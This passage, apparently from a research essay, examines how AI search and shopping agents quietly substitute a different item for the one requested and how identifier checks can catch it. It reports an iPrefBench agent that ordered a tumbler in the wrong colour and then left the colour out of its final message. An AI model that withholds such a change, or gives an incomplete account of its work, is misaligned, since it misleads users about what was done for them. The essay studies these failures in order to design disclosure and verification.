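OpenAI requires apps that display web results to show citations as prominent, clickable links. This rule doesn't require them to show the search queries. None of the documented response formats has a field that indicates whether the returned item matches the one requested. The app's developer could add that check, since the app has both the user's message and the answer.

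### An order for the wrong colour

The clearest example of an undisclosed swap comes from shopping. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents operating a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps and a log of 3,051 actions by its fictional owner. The 130 tasks left out details that the agent had to infer from the log or ask the owner about.

In one task, the owner asked the agent to reorder an insulated tumbler, listed in the log as a 40-ounce Stanley Quencher in cream. The shop no longer had cream, and the owner would have accepted black. The agent found the right model and noticed that cream might be out of stock and that the app had selected Rose Quartz. It pressed "Buy Now" to see what would happen, then placed the order. In its final message, the agent said it had reordered the tumbler and gave the full name and size, but didn't mention the colour.

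The request didn't contain an exact identifier, and the agent had to look up the colour. Once it had, the error was much like sending a part whose number has the wrong last character. The final message named the item accurately but left out the one detail that had changed.

Ning, Cheng and colleagues don't report how often agents swapped items silently. The owner's preferred option was unavailable in 13 of the tasks, and the paper gives examples of two other ways agents handled this badly. One agent tried ten different searches for a missing ribeye steak and reached its 50-step limit with an empty cart. Another placed a weekly grocery order without the owner's usual orange chicken and didn't look for a replacement.

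The overall scores show how a system can look reliable while making such errors. Claude Opus 5, the best agent, completed 91.6% of the required actions but fully succeeded at only 47.7% of the tasks. The benchmark counts placing an order for a tumbler as an action, but scores choosing the right colour separately, under personal details. A company that monitored only whether orders went through would record the order for the pink tumbler as a success.

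The agents also asked few questions. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. They asked 2.3 times as many when the preferred option was unavailable, or very roughly one question for every two such tasks. This suggests that an obvious obstacle prompts some agents to consult the user, though not reliably.

### Failures that users don't report

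Companies can't count on complaints to reveal these errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified a failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

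The 79% includes failures that users noticed, because some people leave without complaining about a bad answer. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is still large for a company that relies on complaints to find failures.

One of the study's most common categories, which Potts and Sudhof call a silent mismatch, resembles substitution, although the study wasn't about search. The assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, and its response is plausible enough that neither side mentions the difference.

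Four newer models were tested on 2,000 of the original prompts to see whether the pattern had lasted. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. No user saw the new answers, so this part of the study can't show whether people would have noticed the errors.

Of the original answers, 15.8% were labelled as containing a silent assumption, compared with 10.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share labelled as generated without clarifying the request fell from 39.5% to 21.7%. The newer model still often filled gaps in a request without telling the user.

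*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of search, instead counted the relevant web pages that a system had read but not credited. It analyzed about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare models. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers.

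A missing credit is a different problem from a swapped item, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest. But a missing link makes it harder for a user to check what the system found. Strauss and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o's small gap between pages read and pages cited was best explained by what its logs disclosed, not by better crediting. Any audit of disclosure that uses company logs would likewise depend on what those logs disclose.

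### What an audit of disclosure would record

Neither these studies nor the citation audits count how often a system that returns the wrong item tells users so. The closest evidence is from the Tow Center's test of news quotations, in which ChatGPT misidentified most of the articles but rarely expressed doubt. Even an expression of doubt tells users less than a statement that the article is not the one they requested. Rao and Callison-Burch had the models put each reference between two tags and scored only its fields, so a warning outside the tags would not have affected the results.

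An audit of disclosure would have to save the identifier as the user typed it, every query the system sent, the results and the complete reply. A person would then judge whether the item was right and whether the reply contained a mismatch statement. Two rates would summarize the outcome:

disclosure rate = (wrong items with a mismatch statement) / (all wrong items)

false alarm rate = (right items with a mismatch statement) / (all right items)

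The audit needs to report the false alarm rate because a system could disclose every change by attaching a warning to every answer. It should also record where the warning appears, since many users will never click a button to see it.

Disclosure rates are hard to measure in practice, mainly because clear swaps are rare when the request includes a full title. If the models had disclosed 7 of the 14 wholesale substitutions in Rao and Callison-Burch's audit, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate would be about 23% to 77%. At the same substitution rate, an audit would need about 20,000 requests to collect 100 swaps.

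An audit would be cheaper if it used requests that are likely to go wrong, such as requests for papers with near-identical titles or for items that the auditors have removed from a test index. For a removed item, the system should reply that it couldn't find it. Such an audit would overstate how often swaps happen, and systems might disclose them more or less readily than in ordinary use. But it would give a first estimate of how often systems tell users about a swap.

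### The case against announcing every rewrite

Announcing every rewritten query would be tiresome and mostly pointless. ChatGPT rewrites almost every query, so the notice would appear on nearly every answer that uses search, and an agent may run dozens of searches for a single answer. Many of the changes are harmless, and people tend to stop reading warnings that are always there. In LangChain's case study, Perplexity's Zhang makes the related argument that a product shouldn't overload users with information before they are curious about it.

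The iPrefBench results show a similar drawback when agents ask more questions. When Ning, Cheng and colleagues had the agent ask about missing details before starting, Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85.0% of the details that only the owner could supply, up from 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Asking at the start also wouldn't have caught the tumbler problem, because the agent learned that cream was unavailable only when it reached the shop.

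These are good arguments against announcing every rewrite but much weaker ones against announcing an identifier mismatch. Mismatches are uncommon, and a program can often detect one by comparing two strings, without judging whether a paraphrase is fair. An accurate warning limited to mismatches would therefore appear on few answers.

Because mismatches are rare, the check also has to be very accurate. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 results are swaps, and the check catches all 5 but also flags 2% of the correct results, perhaps because a preprint has its own DOI or a title lacks its subtitle. Users would then see about 25 warnings, 20 of them false. In doubtful cases, the assistant could give both versions of the identifier and let the user decide whether the difference matters.

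Search details can reasonably stay behind a button, as they do in Copilot, but the answer itself should include a notice of any mismatch. For a purchase, the notice has to come before the order, because an owner who learns afterwards that the tumbler is pink has to arrange a return.

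## Ways to keep an identifier intact

A program can warn about a mismatch only if it still has the string the user typed. The simplest fix is to save that string before a language model rewrites anything and use the saved copy at every later step.

### Finding the string and copying it

Many identifiers have a format that a short pattern can recognize. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, finds DOIs by matching "10.", four to nine digits, a slash and a run of permitted characters. Its pattern for arXiv numbers is four digits, a dot and four or five more digits, with an optional version number. Such patterns work as well for an obscure paper as for a famous one because they use no learned prior.

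Court citations take more work to standardize because lawyers abbreviate the names of law reports in many ways. A US case citation consists of a volume number, the name of a series of law reports and a page number. Free Law Project (2024), a nonprofit that runs the case-law site CourtListener, spent months analyzing more than 50 million citations to identify every known series and its variants. Its lookup tool converts "US" to the standard "U.S."

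Titles have no fixed format, so software has to work out where one begins and ends. *CiteCheck* (2026), a tool for checking references, first applies fixed rules and calls a language model only if the rules fail to recover the main fields. A program could then confirm that the extracted title appears word for word in the user's message.

The program should also copy the string directly into the query instead of asking a model to retype it. Even when Kotte told the rewriter not to change names and numbers, nearly a quarter of the queries scored worse. The model can still write additional queries, as long as one search contains the original string.

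*Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) describes a search system for people who remember a paper's idea but not its title. The system keeps the original request alongside the model's interpretations of it. It treats any paper the model recalls from memory as a guess until a bibliographic database confirms the paper's identity. This stops invented papers, but a real paper on the same idea would still pass, even if it isn't the one the user remembers.

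### Looking up the record

Deterministic resolution means looking up an identifier in a registry that returns its one record or nothing, without ranking results or using a model. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib to do this for references. The tool is roughly 230 lines of Python and passes a DOI, arXiv number, ISBN or PubMed number to the Zotero Translation Server, which draws on Crossref, DBLP, PubMed and other databases. If the DOI of Yamashita's paper on relapse site is in one of those databases, clibib returns that paper's record, no matter how few people have cited it.

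Looking up a title is less certain, because the server may return several candidates. clibib picks the one whose title shares the most words with the query, but accepts a single candidate without comparing it to the query. When the server finds nothing, clibib sends the original text to Crossref's search and ranks up to ten results. As Rao and Callison-Burch describe it, this fallback isn't limited to titles, so a mistyped DOI could produce another paper's record, whereas a strict lookup would return nothing.

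Once a system has found the right record, a program, rather than a model, should copy it. Szeider had Claude search DBLP for papers. When Claude wrote out the references itself, 47.1% were perfect, compared with 82.7% when a program fetched the records from DBLP and saved them to a file. Most of the difference came from details Claude left out, such as DOIs and page numbers.

In the better version, Claude passed on only the record's DBLP key, and did so immediately after finding the paper, because it might garble a key from much earlier in the conversation. With either method, Claude still sometimes chose the wrong record, which copying the key exactly can't fix.

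### Lookup during the search or afterwards

Rao and Callison-Burch tested clibib in two designs on the 931 papers from their audit. In one, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib during the search. Their instructions were to find each paper's DOI or web address online, check the top results, look up the identifier and return the record. Gemini's interface didn't allow this combination of tools.

In the other design, a program looked up each paper in a database after the model had finished. The model then merged its original reference with the database record without searching again.

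| | Lookup during the search | Separate revision step |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Claude | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini |
| Correct fields, before → after | 80.9% → 85.3% | 83.6% → 91.5% |
| Gain (from unrounded figures) | 4.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Wrong fields corrected | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct fields damaged | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5's final accuracy | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude's final accuracy | 84.0% | 87.2% |

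Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models do better when they don't have to search and revise at the same time. That may be true, and the revision step did better on the two models that used both designs. But the comparison favours the revision step in two ways.

The more serious problem is that the program took its lookup key from the benchmark's own record of the requested paper. It used the paper's web address, DOI or title, in that order, and the benchmark has a DOI for 95% of the papers. In the other design, GPT-5 and Claude had only the title and author names in the user's request, so they had to find the identifier themselves and could find the wrong one. The revision step started with this hardest part of the task already done, so its 8.0 points are better read as the gain available to a system that already knows the right identifier.

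The damage rates aren't quite comparable either. When clibib was available during the search, the models rewrote every reference from scratch, and their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Some of the 592 damaged fields, and some of the corrected ones, would probably have changed without clibib. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't repeat the test without the tool to measure this. The revision step edited existing references, so it left less room for random variation.

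The scoring may also be circular, because the Zotero server supplied many of the answers that the researchers scored against. The gain was larger, at 9.8 points, in the three fields where they had also consulted an independent database. This is only partly reassuring, since that database matched just 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers in the original sample.

### Why swapped papers stayed swapped

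Lookup during the search corrected 49.2% of the missing fields and 47.5% of the partly correct ones, but only 18.1% of the fabricated fields and 14.9% of the substituted ones (28 of 188). A missing volume number is easy to fix if the model has the right paper, but a model with the wrong paper looks up the wrong DOI. Had GPT-5 looked up the DOI in its Yamashita reference, clibib would have returned an accurate record of the paper on bladder recurrence, and the wrong reference would have been officially confirmed.

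The revision step should have avoided this because its lookup began from the right paper. It corrected 57.1% of GPT-5's substituted fields, compared with 15.1% for lookup during the search. But those fields include cases such as a preprint's DOI on an otherwise correct reference. Of the 14 references that Rao and Callison-Burch count as wholesale substitutions, only two became fully correct.

They suggest that the databases lacked some of the requested papers. Another possible cause is the model's instructions, which require it to keep its own reference if the two titles don't match, on the assumption that the database returned a different paper. In the Yamashita case, a model that followed these instructions would reject the correct database record. The prompt also leaves out the user's request, so the model can't tell which of the two titles the user wanted. Including the requested title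 would lengthen the prompt only slightly.

### Ranking against the original words

If a registry can't identify the item, the system has to search, and rewritten queries may find useful candidates. A sensible compromise is to let the rewrites add candidates but judge every candidate against the user's own words. V and colleagues built ReformIR, which does this.

ReformIR runs a BM25 search for the original query and for each rewrite, then pools the results. It gives each document in the pool a set of scores: one for each rewrite, one for the original query, and one for the words it shares with documents already judged relevant. A weighted sum of these scores estimates how relevant the document is:

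estimate(d) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A slower model, MonoT5, takes the documents with the highest estimates and scores them against the original query. ReformIR adjusts the weights to fit those scores, so a rewrite that brings in irrelevant documents loses influence. ReformIR then chooses the next batch, and the process stops when MonoT5 has scored a fixed number of documents.

The table shows the share of relevant passages that each system found in its top 50 results, for four yearly sets of web questions. GenQR supplied five rewrites per question.

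| Questions | No rewriting | GenQR | GenQR with rank fusion | GenQR with ReformIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.389 | 0.401 | 0.394 | 0.453 |
| 2020 | 0.478 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.594 |
| 2021 | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.299 |
| 2022 | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.170 |

On the 2021 questions, rewriting alone did worse than no rewriting, but ReformIR did better than both. V and colleagues tuned ReformIR on the 2019 questions, so the other three rows are the fairer test. All the systems in the table used MonoT5, so much of ReformIR's advantage must come from choosing better candidates for MonoT5 to rerank.

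These are topical questions, and I would expect less from ReformIR on a bare part number.

ReformIR's weights start at random, so the first batches could leave out an exact match. MonoT5, a trained model, may also score a near neighbour as highly as the exact match. A search system would still need the rule that puts an exact identifier match first, with ReformIR ranking the rest.

### Comparing titles

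An identifier that resolves isn't necessarily attached to the right item. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* counts a reference as valid, with 100% similarity, if its DOI leads to a working page. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, describe an error this kind of rule can miss. A reference to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" carries an arXiv number that belongs to a paper comparing traditional search with search by language model. No bibliographic record has the survey's title, but a web search finds pages that repeat the reference, and three other checking methods accepted it.

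When a reference's number resolves but the titles differ, *CiteCheck* can give the reference a second review. *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks whether sources support a manuscript's claims, compares the title on the first page of each downloaded PDF with the reference.

The strictness of a title comparison matters a great deal. In the revision design, clibib's record had to pass this test:

similarity = (distinct words in both titles) / (distinct words in either title) ≥ 0.3

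The program converts the titles to lower case, splits them at punctuation, and drops single characters and common words such as "for". Suppose the user wants "Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering", and the lookup returns "Multi-passage BERT: A Globally Normalized BERT Model for Open-domain Question Answering". The first title has seven distinct words left and the second has ten. They share five ("passage", "open", "domain", "question" and "answering") out of twelve in total, so their similarity is 5/12 ≈ 0.42, which is high enough for a different paper to pass.

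The two Yamashita titles score only 0.18, or 0.25 if "after" counts as a word, so the test would catch that swap if it compared the result with the requested title.

Raising the threshold can exclude the right paper. If a user asks for "Multi-passage BERT" and the lookup returns the right paper under its full title, the similarity is 3/10 = 0.30. That is lower than the wrong paper's score, so no single threshold handles both cases. Dropping single characters also gives a score of 1.0 to two papers whose titles differ only in "Part 1" and "Part 2", and it can make two different part numbers identical. Codes need an exact comparison, and titles need to be checked alongside other fields, such as the authors and the year.

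### Comparing several fields and abstaining

CiteAnchor compares a reference with database records field by field and marks each field as matching, contradicted or missing. A missing field counts neither for nor against the reference. CiteAnchor then decides separately whether the reference contains an error and whether the evidence points to one real source. If it points to none or to several, CiteAnchor names no source.

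Tong and colleagues tested CiteAnchor on 423 faulty references from real papers. Human annotators could trace 252 of them to a single source but not the other 171. The table compares CiteAnchor running on GPT-5.6 Luna with the same model using ordinary web search. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Web search | CiteAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right source (of 252) | 194 | 158 |
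| Found the error and named no source (of 171) | 53 | 158 |
| Overall success | 58.4% | 74.7% |

CiteAnchor gave 36 fewer correct answers but 105 more correct refusals. That trade-off suits a program that inserts references into a manuscript, but a librarian who will check every suggestion anyway might prefer the web search.

How the model compared the evidence mattered as much as the evidence. When Tong and colleagues gave the same model the same records but asked for a single overall judgment, success fell to 59.3%, almost the same as with web search.

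### Whether agents recheck a wrong value

An agent could in principle notice a wrong item without a separate check. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested this with ten models on 167 tasks from an e-commerce platform. Each agent took over a partly finished task in which an earlier tool result was correct, plausible but wrong, or visibly missing. Every task had all three versions, and the agent could get the correct value by running the original tool again.

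Depending on the model, agents completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was correct, 51% to 56% when there was a visible failure, and 28% to 40% when the value was wrong. They noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs.

Agents that noticed the problem succeeded 65.5% of the time if they ran the tool again and 38.7% if they didn't. Of the 147 runs that repeated the tool call, 87 recovered the correct value and 60 produced some other value. Some agents obtained usable evidence but then misused it, for example by merging two candidates when the task was to choose one.

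Of the six error types tested, the one most like substitution replaced the right entity with a similar real one. It did the least damage, but agents noticed it only 25.8% of the time and completed 50.7% of the tasks containing it.

Zhang and colleagues then told three models to question every tool result before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but the gains in completed tasks were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before.

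Recovering from an error is probably easier in *RITE* than in a search system. *RITE*'s tools return the right value on a second attempt, whereas an index that ranks the wrong valve first will normally do so again. But a user who types a part number gives the system an exact string to check results against, which many of the *RITE* tasks lacked. A program can run that check every time, without relying on the agent to detect a mismatch.

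### CourtListener

CourtListener offers keyword search, semantic search and citation lookup as separate services. Its website uses keyword search by default, and a button switches to semantic search, which uses embeddings. Gao's *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* gives the example of a search for "tenant evicted for having a dog" that can also find "landlord removed renter for violating pet policy".

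The site remembers the last mode used, so a lawyer who switches to semantic search to explore a topic will still be in that mode the next time, perhaps when looking for one particular case.

CourtListener first offered semantic search through its API, in November 2025. In *Semantic Search API Now Live!*, Gao acknowledges that users who need particular words to appear may be annoyed when a semantic search returns cases without them. Putting those words in quotation marks makes the system run both a semantic and a keyword search and combine the results. Gao describes the quotation marks as a way to ensure that the words appear, but a later announcement explains that top results can come from either search, so a result may lack the quoted phrase. The website highlights the phrase wherever it occurs, which makes its absence easier to spot.

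Citation lookup doesn't rank cases by similarity. Software called Eyecite, which Free Law Project's *Legal Citation APIs* describes, finds the citations in a text. The service then looks up as many as 250 per request and returns a status code for each. Free Law Project documents these outcomes:

| Code | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 200 | The citation is valid and CourtListener has the case |
| 404 | The citation is valid but CourtListener can't find the case |
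| 300 | The citation matches more than one item |
| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but the series is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422" |

A chat assistant could pass these distinctions on to its users. Code 404 doesn't mean that the case is invented, because CourtListener may lack it. With code 300, the assistant can show the matches and ask which one the user meant. With code 200, it still needs to compare the case name in the brief with the one CourtListener returns, because the lookup also succeeds when a brief attaches a real citation to the wrong name.

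### What the repairs cost

Registries are incomplete. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, clibib found no record for 2.8% of lookups in quantum computing but 18.2% in AI. The rate was also higher for recent papers (14.7%) than for popular older ones (10.6%). When a search tool finds no record, it should therefore report "not found in these databases" rather than "does not exist".

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to three databases and asked it to identify bad references. It caught 96.7% of them but also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, often because a single database had no match. If 20 of every 1,000 references were bad, the checker would catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 468.

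GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of valid references even without lookups, so the lookups weren't the only cause of its false alarms. Their effect was clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could use a lookup tool. Checking only whether the DOI resolves produced few false alarms (4.3%) but caught just 21.8% of the bad references.

Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when no database has the record or when a field contradicts it. Their system, which sends only uncertain cases to a language model, caught 99.0% of bad references with 3.7% false alarms. They treat this performance as an upper limit because they developed part of the system alongside the test.

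Mistyped identifiers are harder to deal with. An ISBN ends in a check digit that exposes any single wrong digit, but DOIs and arXiv numbers have no such protection. If one character is wrong, exact lookup may find nothing or return a different paper, and it can't help in either case unless the user also supplied a title or an author to compare.

Stricter checks also cause more refusals, including some for items that a looser system would have found. When the system refuses, it can suggest the nearest match. If a user types RV4471B and the catalog has only RV-4471-B, the system can show that part, point out the difference and wait for confirmation before ordering it.
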